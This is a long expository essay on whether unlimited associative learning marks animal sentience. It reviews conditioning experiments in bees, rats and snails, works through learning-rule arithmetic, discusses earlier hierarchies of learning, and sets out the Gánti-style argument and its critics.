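According to *In Search for the Retrievable Memory Trace in an Insect Brain*, honey bees can learn and distinguish a seemingly unlimited number of odours, including artificial ones, and often learn an odour after a single pairing with sugar.

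Artificial odours are useful here because bees cannot have evolved a response to them. But if an artificial odour resembles that of a real flower, the bee may be extending an old response to it. Training may also only strengthen a weak tendency to respond that the bee already had, as in alpha-conditioning. Experimenters can check for both by testing the bees before training and by swapping the roles of the stimuli for half of the bees.

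*Bumblebees distinguish floral scent patterns* describes an experiment in which bees learned to tell scents arranged in a circle from scents arranged in a cross. In one version, 20 bees found sugar at the circle and bitter quinine at the cross, and 21 bees had the reverse. The first group needed an average of 31 visits to learn which pattern had sugar and the second needed 24, a difference that could be due to chance. Bees that got plain water instead of quinine took about twice as long. When later offered both patterns without sugar, these bees tried to drink more often from the one that had been rewarding.

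Bees also learned to prefer crosses, which an inborn liking for circles could not explain. They transferred what they had learned to visual patterns of the same shape, so they had learned more than a particular smell.

It is less clear that the bees had learned a shape as a whole. A cross has scent at its centre and a circle does not, so a bee could solve the task by checking there. It could then transfer this rule to a visual pattern by checking for colour at the centre. This would still be learning about a new stimulus, but not about a compound. A stricter test would use patterns that have the same parts and differ only in how the parts are arranged.

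### Signals that teach other signals

Besides the experiments with honey bees, Birch and colleagues cite second-order conditioning with smells in fruit flies.

Sensitization and similarity can look like second-order conditioning. A bee that has recently had sugar may respond to any scent, or it may respond to the second scent because it resembles the first. Two control groups address these problems. One gets both scents at separate times, which shows whether their timing matters. The other gets the second scent followed by a first scent that was never paired with sugar, which shows whether the first scent's learned value matters.

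The basic Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot explain second-order conditioning. Suppose the first scent has a value of 1, and the bee now gets both scents together without sugar. The error is 0 − 1 = −1, so with αβ = 0.2 the value of the second scent falls from 0 to −0.2. Under the rule, the bee should learn that the second scent means no food.

Temporal-difference learning fixes this with a small change to the rule. The error becomes the reward plus the value of what comes next, minus the value of the present stimulus. When the first scent follows the second, the error for the second is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and its value rises by 0.2. An animal can therefore show second-order conditioning without learning about compounds, using only one stored value for each stimulus and a way of passing those values backwards in time.

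The same rule limits how long a chain can grow. On each trial without sugar, the first scent loses a fifth of its value, so it becomes less effective at conditioning the second. The second scent's value peaks at 0.41 after four trials and then declines. If the experimenter used the second scent at its peak to condition a third, the third's value could not exceed 0.17, and a fourth conditioned the same way could not exceed 0.07.

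Birch and colleagues envisage animals building long chains of associations. Under this rule, animals could do so only if real rewards kept renewing the earlier links. Pavlov ran into a similar limit with his dogs, getting no further than second-order conditioning with food and third-order conditioning with electric shock.

Birch and colleagues also mention a pond snail that, like *Aplysia*, shows second-order conditioning with simple signals. Second-order conditioning therefore marks the top level only when the chained signals can be new and compound.

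### Learning across a gap

Trace conditioning requires an animal to carry some record of the CS through an interval in which the CS is absent.

The record may be very simple. The calcium that primes a touch cell in *Aplysia* acts as a very brief trace. A longer-lasting chemical trace could bridge a longer gap without any memory of what the stimulus was. For example, if a trace lost half its strength every five seconds, an eighth would remain after 15 seconds, which might be enough to support slow learning.

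The stimulus may also persist after the experimenter turns it off, which is why Birch and colleagues are cautious about the results of odour experiments on bees and flies. If some odour remains when the sugar or shock arrives, the two overlap and the experiment is ordinary delay conditioning.

Lights are better for this purpose because they leave nothing in the air, although they can still leave an after-image in the eye. Another solution is to give the animal two signals, only one of which predicts the US after a gap, and to fill the gap with a distracting stimulus. An animal relying on a faint leftover sensation should then do much worse.

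The evidence is better in vertebrates. Birch and colleagues report that damage to the hippocampus, a region of the forebrain important for memory, impairs trace conditioning in humans, rabbits and rats. Rabbits with such damage can still learn when the sound and the puff of air to the eye overlap, so learning across a gap between the two depends on something that ordinary conditioning does not need.

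There is no settled minimum for the gap between the CS and the US. In 2016, Bronfman and colleagues described a US that follows the CS after a minute or more, but many of the rabbit experiments used gaps of around half a second. A lingering chemical trace like the one in *Aplysia* could bridge a half-second gap, but a gap of a minute would be much harder to explain that way.

### Values that can change

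Reversal learning is the usual test of whether insects can change the value they have assigned to a stimulus. A bee first learns that scent A brings sugar and scent B does not, and then the experimenter switches which scent is rewarded. *Successive Olfactory Reversal Learning in Honeybees* (Komischke, Giurfa and colleagues, 2002) reports that bees can learn to reverse their choice.

Ordinary unlearning can produce a reversal too. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule with αβ = 0.2, A's value falls from 1 to 0.41 after four trials without sugar, while B's value rises from 0 to 0.59. The animal now prefers B, although it has only learned a simple association and then the opposite one. Reversal is therefore weak evidence of a special ability to revise values, unless it is faster than the original learning or gets faster with practice.

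Brain experiments suggest that bees do more than this. *GABAergic feedback signaling into the calyces of the mushroom bodies* reports that bees could still learn simple discriminations, but not a reversal, when the experimenters blocked a group of inhibitory nerve cells that feed back into the mushroom bodies. In earlier work, bees could learn two different discriminations in a row even after a drug silenced their mushroom bodies, so the problem was the conflict between the old lesson and the new one, not learning twice. If reversal were just simple learning repeated, the same treatment should not have disrupted one and spared the other.

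Outcome devaluation, which Birch and colleagues give as an example, is a stricter test. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, while a different kind arrived regardless of what the rats did. They then made some rats ill after eating the earned pellets and others after eating the free ones. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again but gave them no pellets.

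The rats that had become ill after eating the earned pellets pressed less. They had never pressed the lever and then fallen ill, so simple unlearning could not have reduced the lever's value. They must have remembered which food the lever produced and combined this with what they had since learned about the food. A rat that had only stored a strong link between the lever and pressing would have kept pressing as before.

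An animal that stores a single value for each stimulus can pass the reversal test, given enough trials, but not the devaluation test. Evidence that bees can learn reversals therefore does not show that they would stop visiting a flower if its nectar had made them ill when they tasted it elsewhere.

### Three versions of the definition

The definition of UAL has changed since Bronfman and colleagues set out three conditions in 2016. The 2020 version has five features, and Jablonka and Ginsburg listed four capacities in 2025.

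| Feature | 2016 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound stimuli | Condition | Feature | One capacity with novelty: telling apart new patterns with several features |
| Novel stimuli | Condition | Feature | Merged with compound stimuli |
| Second-order conditioning | Condition | Feature | An example of building on earlier learning, alongside generalization, categorization and transfer |
| Trace conditioning | Mentioned, but not a condition | Feature | Capacity |
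| Rewritable value | Part of the mechanism, but not a condition | Feature | Capacity, widened to include different values in different conditions, priorities and trade-offs |

Accounts of unlimited associative learning have always centered on learning about compound and new stimuli, but the list of features has grown. In 2016 an animal could have qualified without being able to learn across a gap in time. Since 2020 that ability has been necessary, if the listed features are taken as requirements.

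The requirement for how the features combine has also become stricter. The 2020 paper says that an animal has UAL if it can succeed in a variety of tasks that test the different features, without saying how many. In 2025 Jablonka and Ginsburg describe the four capacities as "jointly necessary", so an animal that failed one of them would no longer count as having UAL, however well it did on the others.

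The latest version is looser in one respect, because second-order conditioning used to be a requirement in its own right and is now one example of a broader ability. Jablonka and Ginsburg do not say whether transferring a learned rule to new stimuli would be enough instead. If it would, a bumblebee that transfers a pattern from smell to sight might meet the condition without showing second-order conditioning.

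The broader capacity to change values involves a harder task than reversal. For example, a stimulus X may be good in one environment, bad in another and neutral in a third. An animal that only adds up the values of separate stimuli could cope with this by learning that the first environment is good and the second is bad. It could not cope if a second stimulus, Y, were bad in the first environment and good in the second.

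The two good combinations, X with the first environment and Y with the second, together contain the same four elements as the two bad ones. An animal that adds up the values of the elements must therefore give the two pairs equal totals, so it cannot value both good combinations above both bad ones. Psychologists call this problem biconditional discrimination. Durrieu and colleagues mention reports that insects other than flies can solve it. Because the task requires both changeable values and configural learning, it would be a good way to test the 2025 definition.

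### Testing the features together

Birch and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested the features together. Separate successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because one bee may solve negative patterning, another may learn across a time gap, and each may use a mechanism that would not help with the other task. The low success rate in Mansur and colleagues' experiment makes this a practical concern.

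Two recent studies went further by testing the same bees on two features. *Individual consistency in the learning abilities of honey bees* reports experiments on reversal learning and negative patterning, some with lights and some with smells. In one experiment, the single stimuli were a blue checkerboard and a green checkerboard, and the compound was a blue-and-green checkerboard.

Kuklovsky, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Visual learning performance in free-flying honey bees*, trained 30 bees on both tasks with colours. They scored each bee on 20 unrewarded choices after each stage. Their analysis of the reversal included only the 26 bees that got at least 60% correct on the first discrimination.

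Bees that did well on the first discrimination tended to do well on its reversal (a rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement) and on negative patterning (0.61). The correlation between reversal and negative patterning was weaker, at 0.33, and was not statistically significant. Kuklovsky and colleagues take this as support for separate mental modules for flexibility and for learning about compounds. With 26 bees, the study is too small to establish that, since a real correlation of about 0.33 would often fail to reach significance.

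These experiments still test the features one after another. To test them together, an experimenter could teach a harnessed bee negative patterning with a light and a scent, but end each stimulus several seconds before the sugar. To succeed, the bee would have to remember a combination across the gap. The experimenter could then present a new colour just before one of the rewarded stimuli, withhold the sugar, and see whether the bee began to respond to the colour. Finally, the experimenter could reverse the original problem, so that only the combination brought sugar, to test whether the bee could revise what it had learned.

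A failure would be hard to interpret because the procedure is long and a hungry bee in a tube may stop responding for many reasons. It would therefore make sense to test the features in pairs first, starting with negative patterning across a gap.

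## Whether the levels form a single scale

Calling one kind of learning higher than another can mean three things. The higher kind may include the lower ones, so that any animal capable of it is capable of those too. It may have evolved later, or it may need more machinery, such as a brain with extra loops. One of these can be true without the others. For example, flying evolved later than walking, but swifts fly well and can hardly walk.

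The top level, unlimited associative learning (UAL), has five features. If animals often have some of them without the others, UAL is a collection of separate abilities rather than one step on a scale.

### Earlier ranked scales

Animal behaviour researchers ranked kinds of learning long before Ginsburg and Jablonka. William Thorpe's *Learning and Instinct in Animals* (1956) began with habituation and went on to conditioning, trial and error, and insight. EBSCO's *Learning (zoology)* gives a similar list, with habituation as the simplest form. Gregory Razran's *Mind in Evolution* (1971) had eleven levels, and Thomas's *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis* describes eight.

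| Scale | Bottom | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorpe | Habituation | Conditioning, trial and error | Insight |
| Razran | Habituation, sensitization | Several kinds of conditioning | Learning about configurations, then symbols |
| Thomas | Habituation, sensitization | Classical, then operant conditioning | Chains of actions, several discriminations at once, then concepts |
| Ginsburg and Jablonka | Habituation, sensitization | Limited associative learning | UAL, then imagination and symbols |

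The scales put habituation first and conditioning next, but they divide the rest differently. Razran's step from conditioning to configurations is close to Ginsburg and Jablonka's step from limited to unlimited associative learning (UAL). Thomas puts chains of actions on a level of their own, whereas Ginsburg and Jablonka count new sequences of actions as part of UAL. In *Learning in Invertebrates*, McConnell called his own list an incomplete set of partial descriptions in roughly ascending order of complexity.

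The psychologist M. E. Bitterman ranked species rather than types of learning. *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (Macphail, 1987) reviews two of his tests. In serial reversal, the reward switches back and forth between two options, and rats make fewer errors with each switch. In probability learning, one option might be rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%. Rats tended to settle on the better option, which earns a reward 70% of the time. Goldfish tended to choose each option in proportion to how often it was rewarded, which earns a reward only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

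Bitterman called the two patterns "ratlike" and "fishlike", but some species showed both. Turtles were ratlike in spatial problems and fishlike in visual ones. Pigeons were fishlike only in the visual version of probability learning. If these results were right, turtles had no single level. The honey bee may pose the same problem for Ginsburg and Jablonka, since it may learn sights and smells by different mechanisms.

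In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected to the idea of a scale of species. Living animals are the tips of a branching tree, so a rat is no higher than a goldfish and did not descend from one. Ginsburg and Jablonka rank kinds of learning rather than species, which avoids the most serious part of this objection. But they also use living sea slugs and roundworms to illustrate a stage that the ancestors of bees and rats supposedly went through. Macphail explains that for such an inference to work, each lineage would have to add new learning mechanisms in the same order, with each addition depending on the ones before it.

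### Macphail's objection

Macphail surveyed the experiments on habituation, conditioning and more complex tasks, and concluded that nobody had shown any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates. His null hypothesis is that there is no difference, and he proposed to assume this until someone showed one.

His main argument concerns what he and Bitterman called contextual variables, such as how hungry an animal is or how well it sees the stimuli. Rats that had been running for 256 food pellets and were switched to 16 became slower than rats that had only ever had 16. Goldfish switched from 40 worms to 4 did not slow down. Bitterman concluded that rats expect a particular reward and goldfish do not. However, rats running for sugar water also fail to show the effect when the sugar water is suddenly weakened, though they do show it when experimenters measure their drinking instead.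 The goldfish may therefore have failed to slow down because of how they were tested.

Bitterman later produced evidence against his own view. Goldfish learned to nose targets that paired a line with a colour, such as a horizontal line on red and a vertical line on green. They then learned that one line brought food and the other did not. When the fish next chose between plain red and plain green, they learned faster if the rewarded colour was the one that had appeared with the rewarded line. They had evidently linked colour and line in the first stage, a kind of association between stimuli that Bitterman had denied they could form.

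Macphail's hypothesis is compatible with the three-level scale for vertebrates, because Ginsburg and Jablonka put most of them on the top level. His argument casts more doubt on the placement of animals at lower levels. Ginsburg and Jablonka place *Aplysia* and *C. elegans* on the second level because nobody has shown that they can do more, and Macphail points out that researchers have repeatedly found abilities in species that had failed earlier tests.

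Recent reviews disagree about how far Macphail was right. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020) accepts that vertebrates do not differ in kind but argues that they differ in degree, mainly in how carefully an experimenter must arrange the conditions. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) argues from work on birds that intelligence does vary between species and that some intelligent behaviour is not purely associative. If so, the top level groups animals that differ a good deal. That matters little if UAL only has to mark sentience, but it makes the scale a coarse measure of learning ability.

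To control for contextual variables, Thomas proposed using the same stimuli, responses and rewards at neighbouring levels. An animal that passes the easier test must be able to see the stimuli and want the reward, so poor perception or motivation cannot explain why it fails the harder one. He gave rats 300 problems of five trials each, in which they had to pick the odd object out. They chose better than chance on the second trial of a new problem but never on the first. They had learned to identify the rewarded object quickly, but not the rule that the odd one was rewarded.

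A journal rejected that study, and Thomas suspected that many similar failures go unpublished. His method would suit *C. elegans* well. An experimenter could first check that worms learn about a salt and an odour separately, then test them on negative patterning with the same two stimuli.

### Does each level contain the one below?

Any animal that can learn about new compound stimuli can presumably learn about simple ones, so UAL includes limited associative learning almost by definition. Whether associative learning also includes habituation, the lowest level, is an empirical question, and no known animal can be conditioned but cannot habituate.

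In *Aplysia*, conditioning includes the mechanism of sensitization and adds a calcium signal that strengthens the effect in recently active cells. This fits the older idea, which Razran shared, that associative learning evolved by modifying habituation and sensitization.

Habituation may sometimes involve association. In the 1970s Allan Wagner proposed that long-term habituation is partly an association between a stimulus and the place where it occurs. On his account, if a bell keeps ringing in one room, a cat comes to expect the bell there and so responds to it less.

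A simplified version shows how this differs from a fading memory. Suppose the room's prediction of the bell follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule with αβ = 0.2, and the response is 1 minus that prediction. After ten rings, the prediction is 0.89 and the response is 0.11. If the cat then spends ten equally long periods in the silent room, the prediction falls to 0.10 and the response recovers to 0.90. If the cat instead spends that time elsewhere, the prediction stays at 0.89.

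| Where the cat spends the interval | Where it hears the bell again | If habituation is an association with the room |
|---|---|---|
| Elsewhere | The same room | Still habituated |
| In the silent room | The same room | Responds again |
| Elsewhere | A new room | Responds again |

A memory that simply leaks away with time would give the same response in all three cases, however slowly it leaked.

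Dissegna and colleagues show in their review that some habituation depends on place, but in experiments on startle it has often carried over to a new cage. Macphail wrote that habituation does not involve association formation, "or, at least, not overtly".

Where Wagner is right, long-term habituation in a rat belongs on the second level, because the animal has learned that one thing predicts another. The lowest level still includes the habituation of single nerve cells in a laboratory dish, where the cells cannot learn about a room. But researchers cannot assign habituation that lasts for days to a level until they have tested whether it persists in a new place.

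### Did the upper levels evolve later?

Habituation is probably the oldest of the three, since organisms without nerve cells can do it. Associative learning is harder to date because cnidarians, and possibly *Paramecium*, may have inherited it from an ancestor they share with animals that have brains, or may have evolved it separately.

Ginsburg and Jablonka date UAL to the middle of the Cambrian. According to Birch and colleagues, they rely on fossil brains of arthropods and vertebrates that show the kind of layout UAL needs. A fossil can show that a brain region existed but not what the animal could learn with it, so the date depends on how reliably layout indicates learning ability.

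It makes sense to order learning types by when they appeared along a single line of descent. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* follows the line leading to humans over 600 million years and assigns abilities to the stages that Ginsburg and Jablonka describe. Sea slugs are not on that line. Maier notes in *Principles of Animal Psychology* (1964) that most transitional ancestors are gone, so psychologists have to rank surviving animals.

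Animals can also lose abilities during evolution. Birch and colleagues mention that penis worms, a group of marine burrowers, seem to have lost their brains. Land snails and slugs may be a similar case. They are gastropods, like *Aplysia*, and are more closely related to it than to octopuses. If they have UAL and *Aplysia* does not, either UAL evolved a fourth time or the ancestors of *Aplysia* lost it. In the second case, *Aplysia*'s limited learning would have evolved after UAL.

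### Do the upper levels need more machinery?

In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) rank nervous systems by how information flows through them rather than by what the animal can learn. They propose five types and link kinds of learning to them.

| Type of nervous system | Example | Learning it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralized nerve net | Sea anemone | Habituation, sensitization, simple association |
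| Centralized, with information flowing mostly one way | Roundworm | Blocking, patterning, learning across senses |
| Recurrent, with loops that feed signals back | Honey bee | Relations between stimuli separated in time |
| Laminated, with several interacting sets of loops | Rat, octopus | Predicting the results of actions over different timescales |
| Reflective, able to change its own flow of information | Human | Symbolic language |

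The learning types do not match the levels one to one. Limited associative learning appears in animals with nerve nets and animals with centralized brains, and UAL appears in animals with two different kinds of looped brain. The octopus and the rat share a row, although their last common ancestor probably did not have a looped brain.

The patterning entry for roundworms matters most. Bronfman and colleagues hold that *C. elegans* has never shown learning about combinations as wholes, while Barron and colleagues list patterning among the abilities that worms have shown. They may disagree partly because they are referring to different worms and different kinds of patterning. An animal can solve positive patterning by adding up the effects of the separate stimuli, without learning about the combination as a whole.

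The computation gives some support to Barron and colleagues' arrangement. Negative patterning needs only one extra cell between the senses and the response, without any loops, if that cell fires only when A and B are both present and subtracts 2 from their total. Learning across a gap needs something that stays active after the stimulus has ended, such as a loop or a slow chemical trace. Animals could therefore gain compound learning and trace conditioning at different times, by different changes to their wiring.

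More elaborate wiring is not better in every way. Barron and colleagues call their transitions "cumulative but not progressive", and note that a roundworm can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal. They also suggest that new wiring often spread because it saved energy, and that a lineage may have gained no new abilities at first. If so, learning tests might not distinguish an animal just past a transition from one just before it.

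### Why the features might go together

Birch and colleagues call the five features of UAL a natural cluster. They accept that no feature logically implies another, but argue that an animal in the wild would need them together.

A rabbit that has learned to recognize a fox by its shape, colour and smell will seldom meet all of these at once, so it has to recognize the fox from a part, such as a pair of ears above the grass. Psychologists call this pattern completion. If the rabbit then learns that a certain rustle goes with the ears, Birch and colleagues count this as second-order conditioning, because the ears have value only through their association with the whole fox. To tell a fox from a dog, the rabbit must remember one while it examines the other, which takes the sort of memory that trace conditioning needs. Foxes also move their dens and safe places become dangerous, so what the rabbit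 has learned is useful only if the rabbit can revise it.

The argument is a plausible explanation of why evolution might favour the features together, but it is weaker as evidence that they share mechanisms. A hawk benefits from having both good eyesight and strong wings, for example, but injuring a wing does not impair its eyesight.

Irvine (2021), in *Assessing unlimited associative learning as a transition marker*, treats learning about compound stimuli as a test of whether an animal binds features together, and trace conditioning as a test of whether it can hold information over time. This suggests that the two abilities depend on separate mechanisms, so an animal could do well on one test and badly on the other.

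Birch and colleagues draw three predictions from the cluster claim. The features should help one another develop as an animal grows up, species that have one should be more likely to have the others, and brain damage that impairs one should impair others.

### Development

The developmental prediction is the least tested. A good experiment would give some young animals early practice at learning across time gaps and see whether they then learn about compound stimuli sooner than their littermates. Finding only that two features appear at the same age would not be enough, since many abilities mature together for unrelated reasons.

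Even the age at which an ability first appears is difficult to establish. Macphail reports that rats aged 24 or 25 days slowed down sharply after a drop in reward when the reward was milk, but barely slowed down when it was food pellets. Older rats slowed down for both. An experimenter who used only pellets would have concluded that the ability appears later than it does.

### Pond snails and land slugs

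The pond snail *Lymnaea stagnalis* can do second-order conditioning with simple tastes, but when Birch and colleagues wrote, they knew of no experiment that had tested whether it could discriminate between compound stimuli. *Lymnaea* is not a counterexample to the cluster, because nobody knows whether it lacks the other features. It would become one if it failed a well-designed negative patterning test.

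One such failure would not refute the prediction, though, because Birch and colleagues expect a substantial correlation and allow exceptions. Macphail cites a stricter standard from Stuart Sutherland and Nicholas Mackintosh, that if one mechanism explains a set of abilities, a species that shows any of them should show them all. By that standard, *Aplysia* and *Lymnaea* would already be difficult cases for the prediction, since both show second-order conditioning and neither has shown compound learning.

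Testing the weaker prediction requires comparing many species. Suppose researchers test 20 species and find that 6 of the 8 with second-order conditioning can also learn about compounds, but only 2 of the 12 without it can. These rates, 75% and 17%, would be weaker evidence than they appear if the 6 species were four bees and two rodents, because the abilities may have evolved independently only twice among them. Researchers also test bees and rodents far more than snails, so bees and rodents will seem to have more complete sets of features even if the features are unrelated.

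The land snail *Helix* and the slug *Limax* are stronger candidates for UAL. Bronfman and colleagues point to the procerebral lobe, a brain region that takes part in smell learning and supports blocking and second-order conditioning. They add that the animals' smell memory resembles that of mammals at several stages of processing. But they also argue that animals limited to simple reflexes must be capable of some blocking, and a single stored value for each smell is enough for second-order conditioning. The behavioural evidence therefore does not establish UAL, and the case rests mostly on anatomy.

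Experiments on mixtures of smells would help more. In 1989 J. F. Hopfield and Alan Gelperin reported differential conditioning in *Limax* to a compound stimulus and its components. Negative patterning, in which each odour is punished alone but the mixture is not, would be a more demanding test.

### Brain damage

The hippocampus offers the best test of the third prediction, because damage to it impairs trace conditioning but leaves simple delay conditioning largely intact. A similar region in goldfish also seems to be essential for linking events across a gap in time. Birch and colleagues predict that such damage will also affect the other features of UAL, at least to some extent.

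The results for rats vary by feature:

- **Compound stimuli.** Bronfman and colleagues cite experiments in which learning about combinations depended on the hippocampus. In 1989 Jerry Rudy and Robert Sutherland reported that rats with hippocampal damage could not solve negative patterning. In 1993 Terry Davidson and colleagues reported that rats with hippocampal lesions could.
- **Second-order conditioning.** Asaf Gilboa and colleagues reported in 2014 that hippocampal lesions impaired it.
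- **Rewritable value.** In 2000 Laura Corbit and Bernard Balleine found that rats with damage to the upper part of the hippocampus still pressed a lever less once they no longer wanted the food it produced.

These results support a loose version of the prediction, since damage that impairs trace conditioning also impairs some of the other features. They count against a strict version, on which all the features decline together, because the rats could still revise the value of an outcome. The impairments that do occur together might also reflect damage to separate mechanisms in the same brain region.

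Honey bees provide somewhat better evidence for the cluster, because experiments on their mushroom bodies disrupted both patterning and reversal while sparing simple discriminations. However, the experiments interfered with the mushroom bodies in different ways, so they do not show that patterning and reversal depend on the same cells.

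## Why only unlimited associative learning is proposed as a mark of sentience

The definition of unlimited associative learning (UAL) does not mention experience. Even if its five features do belong together, and honey bees, octopuses and rats have all of them, it would not follow that these animals feel anything. Ginsburg and Jablonka connect learning to experience with an argument modelled on research into the origin of life.

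### Unlimited heredity as a mark of life

Biologists disagree about what life is, but they largely agree on which capacities would be enough for it. The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti compiled one list of them. As Jablonka and Ginsburg give it, a living system maintains a boundary, has a metabolism, remains stable, stores information, regulates its interior, grows, reproduces and eventually dies. Gánti also designed the chemoton, a minimal chemical system that would do all this. It consists of three interdependent sets of reactions: one for metabolism, one for the membrane and one for carrying information.

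Gánti then chose unlimited heredity, after which UAL is named, as the one capacity to stand in for the whole list. Unlimited heredity allows open-ended variation. For example, a strand of DNA only 100 letters long has 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁶⁰.

Unlimited heredity is a good mark of life because nothing can have it without other features of life. Birch and colleagues point out that a long, self-copying molecule loose in a chemical soup would soon break down. It needs a metabolism to supply its materials and a membrane to hold everything together. Viruses seem to be an exception, but they depend on living cells to copy them. Researchers can therefore ask when unlimited heredity first appeared without having to agree on what life is.

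Birch and colleagues generalize this into the idea of a transition marker. To find one, researchers list capacities that are jointly sufficient for the condition they want to explain, then look for a single property that requires all of them, at least when it first evolves. The property must also be informative. Language would be a safe marker of sentience, since nobody doubts that people who talk can feel, but it would show only that sentience had arisen by the time modern humans did, which was already known.

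The analogy with life has a weak point. Once something has a metabolism, a boundary, reproduction and the rest, little question remains about whether it is alive. But someone can accept that an animal has every capacity on the list for sentience and still ask whether it feels anything. Jablonka and Ginsburg reply that the processes behind the list constitute experience, just as coupled chemical reactions constitute life. They admit that some gap remains between experience itself and any description of behaviour and brain activity.

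In *On plants and principles*, Linson, Ponkshe and Calvo also object to the analogy. They think basing the framework on unlimited heredity was a critical oversight, since unlimited heredity is a claim about possibilities that the known properties of DNA constrain. Researchers know in some detail how DNA works and what it needs, so they can say that unlimited heredity depends on the rest of the cell, but they know much less about what UAL needs.

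According to *How to Live in the Moment*, a critique of evolutionary research on consciousness, evolutionary reasoning cannot adequately test theories of what consciousness does, and the main evidence must come from experiments on humans and other animals. This criticism only partly applies to Ginsburg and Jablonka, who drew their list of capacities largely from research on human consciousness and used evolutionary reasoning mainly to choose the marker. Birch and colleagues agree that the link between UAL and experience must be tested in humans, since only humans can report what they experienced.

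### The argument step by step

The argument for UAL has the same structure as Gánti's:

1. Eight capacities, the hallmarks of consciousness, are jointly sufficient for sentience in living organisms.
2. An evolved organism that is capable of UAL must have all eight.
3. Therefore, an evolved organism that is capable of UAL is sentient.
4. Habituation, sensitization and limited associative learning do not require all eight, so finding them in an animal does not establish that it is sentient.

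The conclusion in step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 alone. Step 4 explains why the line falls between limited and unlimited associative learning rather than lower in the hierarchy.

Birch and colleagues use "sufficient" to mean sufficient in living organisms, given the actual laws of nature. Some philosophers think there could be "zombies", beings physically identical to humans but without experience. If zombies could exist only under different laws of nature, their possibility would not be an objection to step 1. The argument also does not cover machines, because it is restricted to living organisms.

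The table lists the hallmarks and the reasons that Birch and colleagues give for thinking that UAL requires them.

| Hallmark | What it means | Why UAL would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding and differentiation | Perceiving a blue box, not blueness and boxness separately | To build compound stimuli |
| Global accessibility | Perception, memory and evaluation pool information and broadcast it back to one another | To combine information from several senses |
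| Selective attention | Some stimuli stand out and others fade | To pick a compound stimulus out from its background |
| Intentionality | Representing the world and one's own body | To represent stimuli when storing associations |
| Integration over time | Holding information together for longer than an instant | To learn chains of associations |
| Evaluative system | Treating things as good or bad | To learn from reinforcement at all |
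| Agency and embodiment | Selecting actions and carrying them out with a body | To learn what actions lead to |
| Self–other registration | Telling the effects of one's own movements from outside events | To learn about the world and one's own actions without confusing them |

### Are the hallmarks enough?

Birch and colleagues expect researchers to accept step 1 because the list is long. It includes both the broadcasting of information throughout the brain, which some people think consciousness consists of, and a bodily self, which others think it depends on. Both groups can accept that the whole list is sufficient for consciousness, even if they consider most of it unnecessary. Panpsychists, who think that experience is a basic property of all matter, could also accept this.

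This makes the argument less dependent on any one theory of consciousness, but it may overstate the agreement. Bronfman and colleagues compiled their version of the list by surveying the features that philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists treat as fundamental to consciousness. Researchers who agree that each feature matters may still think the list is incomplete.

On higher-order theories, a mental state becomes conscious only when the animal also represents itself as being in that state. A bee could recognize a blue, round flower, remember it, value it and fly to it, but it would not consciously see the flower unless it also represented itself, in some form, as seeing it. Higher-order theorists therefore reject step 1.

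Birch and colleagues reply that these theorists have no convincing evidence that this extra ingredient is needed and struggle to explain why it would be. Three critics, Brown, LeDoux and Rosenthal, titled their commentary *The Extra Ingredient*. LeDoux and Rosenthal are among the best-known defenders of higher-order theories.

Even if Birch and colleagues are right about the evidence, an unproven theory may still be true. If someone gives higher-order theories a 30% chance of being correct, the argument from UAL could make them at most 70% confident that bees are sentient, unless they also had reason to think that bees represent their own mental states.

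Higher-order theorists use "consciousness" to mean the same felt experience that "sentience" refers to, such as the look of red, and they deny that it can exist without the extra representation.

According to Jablonka and Ginsburg, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey would accept that UAL may be a marker of "cognitive consciousness", in which a brain makes information widely available and uses it intelligently. But he thinks felt experience evolved later, in some birds and mammals, and is evident in imaginative play, memory for particular events and an understanding of what others feel and believe.

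Jablonka and Ginsburg answer that UAL already entails the sense of self central to Humphrey's theory. Their reply depends on step 2, particularly the claim that UAL requires an animal to distinguish itself from the world. That ability is one of the hallmarks least clearly connected to UAL.

### Does UAL need all eight?

Birch and colleagues claim only that UAL needs "some basic form" of each hallmark. But the hallmarks have to mean the same thing in steps 1 and 2. If UAL needs only a very simple kind of binding, while researchers agree that a much richer kind contributes to consciousness, the conclusion does not follow. For the argument to work, UAL must require a version of each hallmark strong enough to count towards sentience.

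Binding is closely connected to UAL. To solve negative patterning, an animal must register the combination of stimuli. But one extra nerve cell could do this, and few researchers would call that perceiving a unified object. The case for binding is stronger if the animal can do the same with many new combinations, since it is unlikely to have a cell ready for each one.

**Integration over time** is also a good match, because trace conditioning tests it directly. Birch and colleagues list working memory as one of the mechanisms behind this hallmark, so trace conditioning is strong evidence of the hallmark only when the gap between stimuli is too long for a lingering chemical trace to bridge.

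**An evaluative system** is necessary for any learning from reward or punishment, so *Aplysia* has one too. UAL also requires an animal to revise values quickly, as the rats in the devaluation experiment did, and this flexibility distinguishes it from limited associative learning.

**Global accessibility** is less secure, partly because of how Birch and colleagues define UAL. They say that UAL needs global accessibility to combine several senses, but their definition allows a compound stimulus to come from a single sense. An animal that learned only about complex smells could therefore meet all five conditions. Even combining senses would not prove that information is broadcast across the brain, because signals from the eyes and the antennae could meet in one area that controls the tongue without reaching the rest.

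Bronfman and colleagues offer a better reason to expect broadcasting. They argue that recognizing compound stimuli requires signals to travel in both directions, as the brain compares what the senses detect with predictions based on memory. Sensory information, memories and values would then have to affect one another. But this is one theory of how brains recognize patterns, and researchers would need to show that it holds for animals with UAL.

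Selective attention plausibly helps an animal pick out a compound stimulus in a meadow full of flowers, but a harnessed bee in a quiet laboratory has much less to ignore. Bronfman and colleagues also mention that animals learn only when an outcome surprises them, which excludes most of what they perceive from learning. But blocking involves the same kind of selection and does not require UAL.

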